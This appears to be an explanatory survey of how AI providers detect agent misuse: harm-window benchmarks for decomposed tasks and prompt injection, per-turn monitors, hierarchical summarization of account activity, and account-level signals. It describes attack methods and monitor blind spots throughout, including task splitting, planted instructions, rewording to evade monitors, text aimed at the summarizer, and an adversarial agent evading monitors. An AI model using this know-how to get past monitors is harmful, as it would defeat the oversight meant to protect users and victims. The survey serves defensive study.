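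The other half covers prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had asked. The researchers took recorded runs of AgentDojo, an existing test of such attacks, and cut each one around the point where the agent reads the planted text. Gemma then wrote different continuations. In 1,881 sessions the agent obeys the planted instruction, and in 947 it ignores it and finishes the user's task. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are decomposition sessions that end with the agent refusing.

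No tools ran, and one model wrote nearly all of the agent's side. Gemma was also given the attacker's goal when it wrote the decomposition sessions, so it could have left clues that real sessions wouldn't contain. To test this, the researchers had it rewrite 50 harmful sessions without being shown the goal. The full-history content monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewrites, so such clues seem to have had little effect. But made-up tool results may differ from real ones in other ways that help a monitor.

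### The harm window

Many tests give each finished session a single verdict, which doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the session in time to prevent the harm. *ATBench* (2026), for example, labels whole sessions safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps.

Pramod and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a phishing session of 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The user never states the overall goal. Early requests have the agent look up public information about a fictional company, and at message 14 it saves a draft of an email meant to trick employees into giving up their passwords. At message 24 the user asks it to send the email, and it starts on that task at 25. An email goes out at message 32. The agent collects the replies at messages 41 to 44 and logs in with a stolen password at 51. At message 67 it announces that it will send the company's financial information to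 the attacker. It does so at 68 and gives its final report at 71.

The researchers mark three points in a session like this:

- E, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself. Here E = 25. The draft at message 14 doesn't count, because a draft that nobody sends hasn't hurt anyone.
- O, the goal onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to the overall harmful goal. Here O = 67.
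- O_exec, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after O, or O itself if no call follows. Here O_exec = 68.

The harm window W runs from E to O_exec, so in this session it covers messages 25 to 68. A first flag at message 14 is early, one at 25 or 67 is on time, and one at 71 is late. Half of the decomposition windows are 10 messages or shorter. The injection windows have a median length of two messages, because the agent announces the harmful action and then immediately carries it out.

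If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the aim is to choose the monitor and its threshold so as to

maximize P(t* ∈ W | the session is harmful)

subject to P(the monitor flags anything | the session is harmless) ≤ α

The researchers set α to 10%, which would swamp reviewers with false alarms in real traffic, where abuse is rare. They couldn't go much lower, because at a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations they checked with Gemma (three core designs and two kinds of attack) had no usable threshold. The monitors gave too many harmless sessions the highest possible score, and no threshold can separate sessions with the same score.

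The position of E also depends partly on judgment. Claude Opus 5 chose it for every decomposition session without seeing the attacker's stated goal, and no human labeled any of the sessions. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful sessions, it found no action that was harmful in itself, so the recall and timing results exclude those sessions. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given 40 of the sessions, it picked exactly the same message in 27. A difference of a few points in how often two monitors hit the window therefore doesn't mean much.

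### Early flags on split-up tasks

The table shows results with Gemma as the monitor. Recall and the share of first flags that fall inside the window are both measured at false-positive rates of up to 10% of harmless sessions.

| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | In window, threshold set in advance | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
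| Single message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Full history, judging content | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Full history, judging actions | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 26% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 36% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

On decomposition, the full-history content monitor has the highest AUC and the highest recall, 95.6%, but its first flag falls inside the harm window in only 17% of harmful sessions. Extract-and-evaluate has the best timing, with its first flag inside the window in 50% of harmful sessions.

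Even these timing figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test sessions themselves, while a provider has to set its threshold beforehand. When they set it beforehand, using a separate tenth of the harmless sessions and averaging over 500 random splits, the content monitor raised an alert within the window only 4% of the time. The action monitor's rate fell from 43% to 26%, below that of the single-message monitor. Recall hardly changed.

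Nearly all the badly timed flags are early. With a threshold set in advance, every monitor reported flagged at most 3% of harmful sessions late. The content monitor does so badly partly because it also scores the user's messages. In the phishing session, it might flag the request at message 24, one message before the agent acts on it. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, the content monitor's share of flags in the window rose from 17% to 41%. For an API provider, it hardly matters whether the monitor flags the request or the response, because both belong to the same exchange.

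Other flags come much earlier. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message or profiling a private person from public web pages. In two more cases, the label was probably a few steps late. The last flag had no good reason.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern a month earlier, using labels that people had checked. Its window for stopping the agent opens at the first visible sign of risk and closes just before the step that makes harm irreversible. GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, stopped the agent inside the window and named the right type of risk in 41% of 1,139 sessions. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of sessions and too late in 0.4%. The hazards come from careless agents rather than abusive customers, so the result supports only the finding about timing.

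Alarming words explain some of the early stops. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops, about 16%, moved into the window. Neither study tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may have better timing.

A test that only checks whether the monitor intervened before the first hazardous action counts an early flag as a success. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports 96.3% on a measure of that kind. A provider looking for abusive customers might also count an early flag as a success, since the person behind the phishing session was already abusive at message 14. But someone preparing a security training course could have an agent write the same draft. Most of the harmless sessions in the decomposition benchmark are ordinary multi-step tasks, so a 10% false-positive rate on them doesn't show how often a monitor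 would flag someone preparing such a course.

### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with 8,000 harmful dialogues and 8,000 harmless ones. In the harmful dialogues, an automated attacker pursues harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through a series of innocent-looking questions. The harmless dialogues use the same technical vocabulary, which makes them harder to tell apart from the harmful ones. None of the dialogues involve tools.

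Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the model's next response before the user receives it. It is meant to block the first response that would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful goal. They argue that a monitor which reads only the user's questions can't tell when this happens, because the same question may get a vague answer or a detailed one.

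TurnGate is a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It was first trained on examples labeled turn by turn. The next stage rewarded it for letting earlier turns through and blocking at exactly the right one, and penalized it for blocking too soon, missing the right turn or blocking a harmless dialogue.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues let through | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Blocked too early | Missed |
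|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2, questions only | 65% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Same small model trained on whole-dialogue labels | 61% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| TurnGate | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The sequential monitor, which uses the design from the DecomposedHarm paper, wrongly stopped 35% of harmless dialogues in this test and missed 41% of harmful ones. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors with the same basic design could catch about 94% of harmful sessions while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The two tests use different models and thresholds, but the lookalike dialogues probably account for a good part of the gap. If so, the high recall on decomposition is partly due to the harmless sessions being easy to recognize.

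Labels for individual turns clearly help, since the same small model stopped 63% of attacks too early when it was trained only on whole dialogues. But TurnGate's advantage depends on training that resembles the attack. It missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity. It also blocked about one in six harmless dialogues, which is far too many for live traffic.

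### Why content-judging monitors fail on prompt injection

The full-history content monitor's AUC on prompt injection is 0.521, barely better than guessing. This is because it rates the words in the conversation, and every injection session in the benchmark contains the planted instruction, including the harmless sessions in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless sessions, so no usable threshold could bring its false-positive rate below that.

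The two groups differ in what the agent does next. The action monitor reads the same history, but its prompt is to judge the agent's current action and use everything else as context. Its AUC on injection is 0.985. On decomposition, judging actions lowers AUC only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952.

Pramod and colleagues checked this by changing one of the original DecomposedHarm prompts, which gives the monitor only user messages and tool results. They added the agent's messages and asked the monitor to judge the latest action. AUC on injection rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6.

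Specialized guard models had a milder version of the same problem. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on decomposition and 0.803 on injection, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.897 on decomposition and 0.634 on injection. Giving Llama Guard a policy list written for the benchmark made no difference on injection. These models sort text into categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent obeying someone other than its user.

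Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, also found that general models outperform specialized guards on sessions with tool calls. They tested 13 general models and seven guards on more than 1,000 cases, and accuracy held up as sessions got longer. They attribute the differences mainly to how well a model reads structured data, because scores on their test correlated with scores on structured-data tests (0.79) and were almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance. Pramod and colleagues doubt this explanation, because their guards' AUC changed by at most 0.019 when they reformatted the transcripts so that each message stood alone. This suggests that the guards did poorly because they were checking for the wrong thing, rather than because they had trouble reading the sessions.

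Some newer guards judge each action before it happens. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues trained a model to detect unsafe tool calls before they run. Accuracy varies a lot with the test. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 judged 94% of steps correctly on one part of the ToolSafe benchmark and only 69% on another. API providers are well placed to use such guards because the model's tool call passes through their servers before the customer's software carries it out. But the check has to finish before the provider sends the response, so an offline monitor can't prevent the action even if it flags it within the harm window.

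### Hijacked agents and innocent accounts

When planted text hijacks an agent, an innocent account holder looks guilty. Suppose a company's agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction and sends confidential files to a stranger. In the API traffic, the company's account appears to have stolen data. An action monitor is right to flag this, and it catches nearly every such case in the benchmark. But the provider can't tell from the suspicion score who gave the instruction, and suspending the account would punish the victim.

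The provider therefore also needs to judge where the instruction came from. One clue is whether the action relates to the user's request. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the instruction or unsafe. A phishing email is unsafe but related if the user asked for it, and both unsafe and unrelated if nobody did, but the guard gives only one label.

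Other monitors test what caused an agent's action. Pramod and colleagues describe MELON, a detector that reruns each step with the user's task hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, something it read probably prompted the call. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* presents a system that maps how data and trust pass from one step to the next, then uses the map to reason about what would have happened under different conditions.

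None of this fully settles who is to blame, because the customer's own software supplies most tool results, so a planted instruction could have come from an outsider or from the customer. Finding one is a reason to investigate before suspending an account, but it doesn't prove the customer innocent.

### Flags on requests the agent refuses

To test how monitors treat refusals, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful decomposition sessions up to a certain point and had the agent refuse there. In one version, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything the researchers count as harmful, and they treat any flag on the session as a false positive.

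On most models, monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, at thresholds that kept false alarms on ordinary harmless sessions to 10%. Almost all the flags came before the refusal, while the agent was doing preparatory work. The percentages are approximate because the refusal points come from an older set of labels, and the final labels moved the first harmful step in more than half of the sessions.

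The full-history content monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the refusals on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. On nearly every model, it also gave the refusal message itself an average score of at least 8 out of 10. A typical refusal includes an explanation, for example that the tasks together seem to be fraud, and a monitor that rates the intent of the tasks treats this as evidence of harmful intent.

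Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose. They can't help stop an agent that has already refused, and they take up reviewers' time. But a provider enforcing a usage policy would still want to know about a customer who spent 24 messages setting up a phishing campaign, even if the agent refused at the 25th. The researchers accept that such sessions are grounds for suspicion.

If an agent refuses an instruction planted through prompt injection, the attempt is not evidence against the customer. A provider that wants to learn from refused requests therefore has to record whether each request came from the user or a tool result.

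### Attackers who adapt

The benchmark's transcripts are fixed, so they don't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma reword parts of harmful sessions that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts per session and feedback after each one. Gemma got at most 5 of 40 sessions past a monitor while keeping them harmful. Against the action monitor at its 10% threshold, it succeeded in none of the 40 injection sessions and one of the 40 decomposition sessions.

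That is encouraging, but the attacker could change only the wording, not what the agent did. The researchers contrast it with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself is the adversary and chooses its actions to avoid suspicion. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten tries. An abusive customer probably falls between these cases, because they can change the requests but don't directly control the agent's actions.

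Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate against a live attacker that reads each response and tries another route when it is blocked. The attacker reached its goal in 26% of cases after one round of five attempts, and in just under 68% after five rounds. TurnGate still did better than the other monitors in the comparison.

In these tests, a block only ends the conversation, so the attacker can start again without further consequences. A real customer's failed attempts can stay on the account's record, but the step-by-step monitors in these studies don't use that record because they carry over no information from earlier sessions.

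## Summarizing long sessions and whole accounts

Evidence from earlier sessions is hard to use because an account's history may contain far more text than a model can read at once. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described how Anthropic handles this with hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes each exchange and then summarizes the summaries. Anthropic built the system to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. The company also uses it to look for harmful cyber activity, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

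### How the two stages work

The first stage reads a prompt and its response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used.

In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative exchanges so that a reviewer can check the originals. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns one. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which reports its staff should read. The first stage can also assign tiers to single exchanges, in which case it works much like an ordinary classifier.

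For example, 400 exchanges averaging 50,000 tokens contain 20 million tokens. At 300 tokens each, their summaries total 120,000 tokens, or 0.6% of the original length, so one model can read them all in a single pass in the second stage.

Suppose an account is running a click farm. In each exchange, the agent opens a web page and clicks something at the user's request. A classifier correctly gives each exchange a low score, so the average across 400 exchanges is also low. The first-stage summaries look just as innocent. One might record that the agent opened a gardening site, clicked an advertisement for lawnmowers, and loaded the advertiser's page.

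The second stage, though, compares 400 such summaries, and the repetition across them is evidence of fraud that no single summary contains. The summaries describe clicks on advertisements across hundreds of unrelated sites, with no purchases or bug reports. A software tester's summaries would mostly concern one site and mention whether the button worked.

This depends on the first stage keeping the right facts. If each summary recorded only that the user tested a button on a website, the second stage would receive 400 descriptions of website testing.

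### Harms missing from the specification

A classifier usually detects only the kinds of harm that its developers trained it on. Having people read unflagged traffic to find other kinds would be impractical and intrude on customers' privacy. Anthropic's summarization prompt lists potential harms, but it also includes an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe precisely. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

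That catch is useful, but it is a single example, and Sumers and colleagues don't report how many open-ended flags were false alarms. The instruction also covers only overt harm. Buying explosive precursors is obviously concerning, but a new kind of fraud made of ordinary steps might not stand out even in the second summary.

Anthropic uses the method alongside classifiers and Clio, a separate system that groups many users' conversations by topic.

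### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-stage summaries with the original prompts and responses, using both real traffic and internal red-teaming. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (nothing made up) and for completeness (everything important captured). "Mostly" allowed minor deficiencies, and "No" meant that critical information was misleading or missing.

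The summaries came from an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raters gave 96% of them "Mostly" or better for accuracy, which Anthropic considered good enough for judging harm, and found 98% sufficiently complete. Sumers and colleagues don't give the sample size or separate the results for harmful exchanges. If most of the sample was harmless, a summarizer could get these scores and still do considerably worse on the few harmful exchanges.

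The usage reports are harder to check because they contain inferences about whole patterns of activity. A reviewer read each report and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The team measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against these judgments and used the results to improve the prompt. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable but don't publish the precision or recall figures.

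Recall measured against reviewers' judgments would probably be too high. If a report made an abusive account look harmless, the reviewer had no reason to open the prompts and would repeat the report's error. A better estimate would require people to read the original traffic of some accounts with harmless-looking reports, or to plant known abuse and measure how much of it the system finds.

Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behavior Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Serious abuse of computer use may have been rare then, but it's hard to know without a recall figure.

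### An independent test on short tasks

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method outside Anthropic. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 malicious tasks. Half are common malicious prompts, such as a request for fake news. The other 52 require harmful actions on a computer, such as disabling the firewall, adding a hidden administrator account or deleting the system logs. The agent works in an isolated environment for up to 15 steps, and a program checks the final state of the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the computer tasks and GPT-5 completed 42%.

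Tian and colleagues then had GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet monitor nine agents. Each monitor judged the task after every step, and a single flag counted as a detection. The paper's headline figure, an average "monitoring accuracy" of 77%, is the mean over all 36 monitor-agent pairs on the 52 computer tasks. For this figure, the monitors read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

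This figure is recall, despite its name. Tian and colleagues tested the monitors only on malicious tasks, so they report no false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 77% also includes tasks that the agent refused. When the monitors were given only the agents' actions, the mean fell to about 65%, although that average excludes tasks the agent refused immediately.

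The monitors missed nearly a quarter of the tasks even though many of the instructions were openly malicious. One instruction was for the agent to move image files "stealthily" for later "unauthorized exfiltration". An abuser who splits up the task wouldn't include such obvious clues.

The result for hierarchical summarization is based on much less data. Tian and colleagues report it for one agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, and two monitors. The improvement is up to 13%, with the larger gain for the newer monitor, Claude Sonnet 4. With 52 tasks, that is about seven more detections if the figure is in percentage points, or five if it is relative. This result also lacks a false-positive rate, so some of the gain could come from the monitors flagging more of everything.

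CUAHarm also tests only part of the method. Its second summary combines the steps of one short task, while Anthropic's version combines hundreds of exchanges from one user. The gain suggests that summaries help a monitor interpret low-level commands, but it doesn't establish how well they reveal a pattern spread over weeks.

### Longer sessions and newer models

Tests from 2026 use longer sessions and newer models, but the most relevant ones measure how well a model understands a session, not how well it detects misuse. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested models on 12 real agent transcripts totaling 112 megabytes, with questions such as which files the agent had changed. One version of the test gave models the end of the raw transcript, up to 100,000 characters. Another gave them a compact overview that an ordinary program had compiled from the whole transcript, with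 counts, files and key facts.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 out of 1 with the overview and 0.48 with the raw text. The overview also reduced the cost for the 12 transcripts from $2.37 to $0.42. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.85 with the overview for $0.08. The difference between the overview and the raw text was greatest for questions about the whole session. On questions about the files the agent had touched, models scored at most 0.20 from the raw text and close to 1 from the overview.

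Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions and the overview together, so the test provides little evidence about facts the overview leaves out. Still, it suggests that a provider could usefully supplement written summaries by having a program count the advertisements clicked or the machines contacted, instead of relying on a model to detect the repetition in 400 paragraphs.

Links back to the original text also seem to help. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding decisions in an agent's work that its user should check. The paper's system groups related evidence and records the source of each piece. It improved results in most settings, but on 100 real coding sessions no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even though the eight included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

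Some monitors also get much worse as sessions get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. A provider would therefore need to test the second stage with as many summaries as that stage will receive in practice.

### Details lost in compression

Once a summary leaves something out, a later stage can't recover it from the summary. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, states the problem formally. If H is a full history and C(H) is its summary, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

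C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose one agent scans a network its user owns, and another scans a hospital's network without permission. If both summaries record only that the user had the agent scan a network for weaknesses, even a perfect second-stage model can't distinguish the two cases.

Research on compaction, in which an agent replaces its older history with a summary, suggests that telling the summarizer what to keep is an unreliable remedy. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined which of the user's rules survive compaction in a programming test with three rules against cheating and in 44 real coding sessions. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) measured how many safety rules survive repeated rounds of compaction.

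| Test | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Three anti-cheating rules, GPT-5.3-Codex, per compaction | 9% |
| Three anti-cheating rules, Claude Opus 4.6, per compaction | 83% |
| 269 user constraints in real coding sessions | About 81% |
| Safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6, after one round | 53% |
| Safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by round five | 10% |

These summaries are meant to help an agent continue its work, so a summarizer built for monitoring might do better. But the prompts in the anti-cheating and safety-rule tests explicitly asked the model to keep this kind of information. Results also varied greatly between models, so Anthropic's 98% for one model in 2024 doesn't carry over to another.

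In the real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can work out from its own files what it was building, but not how it was told to behave. Losing those instructions also matters for a monitor, because an instruction to leave no trace in the logs could be the best evidence of intent in the session.

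The method should be much better at finding repetitive abuse than abuse that depends on a few decisive steps, because summaries sometimes omit critical details. If 2% of summaries do so, the click farm's usage report loses about eight of its 400 clicks and looks the same. But if recognizing a campaign requires ten particular exchanges, the chance that at least one of their summaries omits something critical is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

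This problem is worse for very busy accounts, because an account with 100,000 exchanges produces far more summaries than fit in one usage report. The provider can add a third layer of summaries, which compresses the text again, or sample the exchanges. With a random sample of 400, any one decisive exchange has a 0.4% chance of being included.

Reviewers can use the citations in the usage report to find the original text, but the second stage is unlikely to cite an exchange whose summary looks dull. Random checks help only a little, because a reviewer who opens 20 of 400 exchanges has a 5% chance of finding the one that matters.

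### Running summaries

Some monitors update one summary as the agent works instead of summarizing each exchange separately. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes MAGE, a system that keeps short, security-focused notes on the session and updates them before the agent acts, so that later text doesn't obscure early warning signs.

MAGE has to choose what to write down before the session is over, so it can miss details that only matter later. Registering a web address, for example, looks routine until the agent uses it in a phishing email 40 messages later. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares MAGE with the paper's own system, also called TRACE. As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's score on a safety test fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. TRACE compresses the whole session at the end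 and then judges the original text with the compressed version as a guide.

TRACE's own developers ran this comparison, and 8,000 words is short for an agent session. TRACE also loses much of the efficiency that makes summaries attractive, since it still has to process everything. Its compressed version is 16 lists of numbers, which a human reviewer can't read.

Some evidence supports running notes. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. Giving the monitor more history didn't help, and only a monitor that tracked the buildup of suspicion caught the agent.

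In Anthropic's system, the first stage also must select details without access to the account's other exchanges. A provider that still has the original exchanges can partly correct for this by summarizing them again with a specific suspicion in mind. For the click farm, the provider could have the new summaries include who owned each advertisement.

### Relying on the user's stated purpose

The first-stage summary covers the user's intent, but the user may lie about it. Suppose an intruder begins every session by claiming to be a hired security tester. If the summarizer treats the claim as true, the second stage receives hundreds of summaries that all describe authorized testing. They seem to confirm each other, although they all rest on the same unverified claim.

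CUAHarm describes a related mistake by a monitor. A user asked an agent to overheat the processor so that the computer would shut down. With access to the agent's reasoning, the monitor classified this as a legitimate stress test. Given the same commands without the reasoning, it flagged the task as malicious. On average, though, the extra context helped the monitors, so removing it would probably do more harm than good. A safer design would record the stated purpose separately from what the agent did, and label the purpose as a claim.

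An abuser could also put text in a prompt to influence the summarizer directly. Anthropic keeps the exact summarization prompt secret to make such attacks harder. Sumers and colleagues don't report how well their summarizer resists these attacks.

### Cost and delay

Most of the cost is in the first stage, where a language model reads every prompt and response in full and writes only a few hundred tokens about them. If the summarizer is as large as the model it monitors, it roughly doubles the compute used to process input. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, so summarizing all traffic would be very expensive. The company has described using the method for particular areas, such as computer use and cyber activity.

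Each agent request repeats the earlier history, so summarizing every request in a 200-request session in full can mean reading about 20.9 million tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads only the new step and a 1,000-token running summary reads about 400,000 tokens in total, roughly a fiftieth as many. Summarizing only the last request would mean reading even fewer tokens, but compaction may already have removed the early steps from it.

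Summarizing doesn't have to slow the agent down. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a monitor for computer-use agents that summarizes each completed action while the agent continues working, so the summary is ready when the monitor checks the next action.

Usage reports take longer because a pattern has to build up first. Anthropic's staff then review the account before issuing a warning or a ban. A report after one week can still help stop most of a click farm's planned month of activity, but it can't undo a data theft that took two hours. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can recall stolen data.

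Reports also can't go back indefinitely. Anthropic normally deletes prompts to its Fable and Mythos models after 30 days, so the early prompts in a campaign lasting several months will be deleted before it ends unless a monitor flags the activity first.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer chatbot, can take into account before it replies. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries currently cover only these subjects, but OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

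## Signals gathered over the life of an account

A usage report covers what a customer asked for and what the agent did. A provider also has records from the life of the account that show how often classifiers flagged it, when its requests arrive, where they come from and who pays for them. These records are small, and the provider can keep many of them after deleting the prompts. They can make an account stand out even when every exchange looks harmless.

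### Content signals and conduct signals

Providers don't publish full lists of the signals they use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, mentions only "a variety of signals". The table lists the obvious candidates, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Signal | Type | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or severe classifier flags | Content | Repeated attempts at forbidden work | A job in security, medicine or another sensitive field |
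| Near-copies of refused requests | Content | Someone looking for wording that gets through | A user rephrasing after a mistaken refusal, or software that retries automatically |
| High request rate, activity at all hours | Conduct | Automated abuse, or many people sharing one account | A scheduled job, an agent, or users in many time zones |
| Sudden change in subject, volume or tools | Both | A stolen key | A new product or a new team |
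| Failed payments, frequently changing cards | Conduct | Stolen cards | An expired card |
| New or unusual location | Conduct | A stolen key, or a user in a restricted region | Travel, a VPN, or a move to another data center |
| Missing or inconsistent identity details | Conduct | Someone hiding who they are | A small business, or a person who values privacy |

Content signals miss whatever the classifiers behind them miss, including tasks split across requests. Conduct signals don't depend on how prompts are worded, and a provider can record them without storing any prompts, which makes them useful for customers with zero data retention. But they can't establish a violation, because legitimate agents now routinely send 5,000 requests at three in the morning too.

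The two types are most useful together. Suppose one account in 10,000 is stolen, a sudden change in use appears in 60% of stolen accounts and 2% of honest ones, and flags for cyberattack content appear in 50% of stolen accounts and 1% of honest ones. An account with a sudden change in use then has about a one in 330 chance of being stolen. An account with both signals has about a 13% chance, if the signals are independent. Often they won't be, because a company that has just hired a security team will show both.

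One severe flag can matter more than a long run of mild ones. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* (December 2025) reports that OpenAI considers severity, repeat behavior and legal obligations when enforcing its policies. The Astra system card says OpenAI may also act against work that could serve either defense or attack if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain several exploits together.

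Near-copies of refused requests are probably the most direct sign that someone is trying to get around a safeguard. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a sign of misuse, along with sudden shifts in what a user is trying to do. This position paper argues for using these signals but doesn't measure how well they work.

To find near-copies, a provider can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of refused requests:

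similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two requests' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the requests have little in common. If an account sends 40 requests in an hour that all score above 0.95 against the same refused request, exact copies suggest retry software, while small variations suggest best-of-N jailbreaking. The method is poor at detecting a prohibited task split across several requests, because those requests needn't resemble each other or anything the model has refused.

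Honest users also send near-copies of flagged requests, sometimes because they were told they could rephrase. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example of a flagged chat with a notice inviting the user to rephrase the request if the flag seems wrong.

A sudden change in use is the main sign of a stolen API key, the secret code that lets software send requests as a particular customer. Suppose a company's support chatbot averages 2,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 300. One night the account sends 9,000, most of them containing shell commands, from a country where the company has no staff. The volume alone is 23 standard deviations above the average. The provider should disable the key and call the customer rather than ban them. Detecting a change requires a history to compare against, so this signal can't help with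 an account that an abuser opened last week.

Payment, location and identity data mostly affect how much suspicion an account starts with, though a card used on several accounts can also link them. A company with a confirmed address and two years of paid invoices has more to lose than a customer who opened an account yesterday. These signals are also the most likely to be unfair, because someone who lives in a country treated as high-risk or lacks standard documents looks riskier without having done anything wrong.

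### One account, thousands of end users

These signals describe the account as a whole, but a business account may carry requests from thousands of people. Suppose an app has 20,000 users who each send 50 requests a month, and the provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The account collects about 500 false flags a month. One abusive user whose 50 requests draw 20 flags raises the total to about 520, which is within normal monthly variation. If the provider could look at that user alone, it would see a flag rate of 40%, about 800 times the average.

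OpenAI asks customers to attach a safety identifier to each request. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this is a string unique to each end user. The customer should hash the username or email address (scramble it with a one-way function) so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID. The identifier replaces an older "user" field, as OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* explains.

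Other companies use similar identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that forwards customers' requests to AI providers and can pass end-user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 2024, Microsoft had a dashboard that showed Azure customers which of their users might be abusive. It depended on user information that customers chose to send, according to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*.

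Identifiers also limit the damage from enforcement. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may temporarily revoke a whole organization's access if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. If the organization sends identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Customers can have notices about an end user sent directly to their own investigators, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

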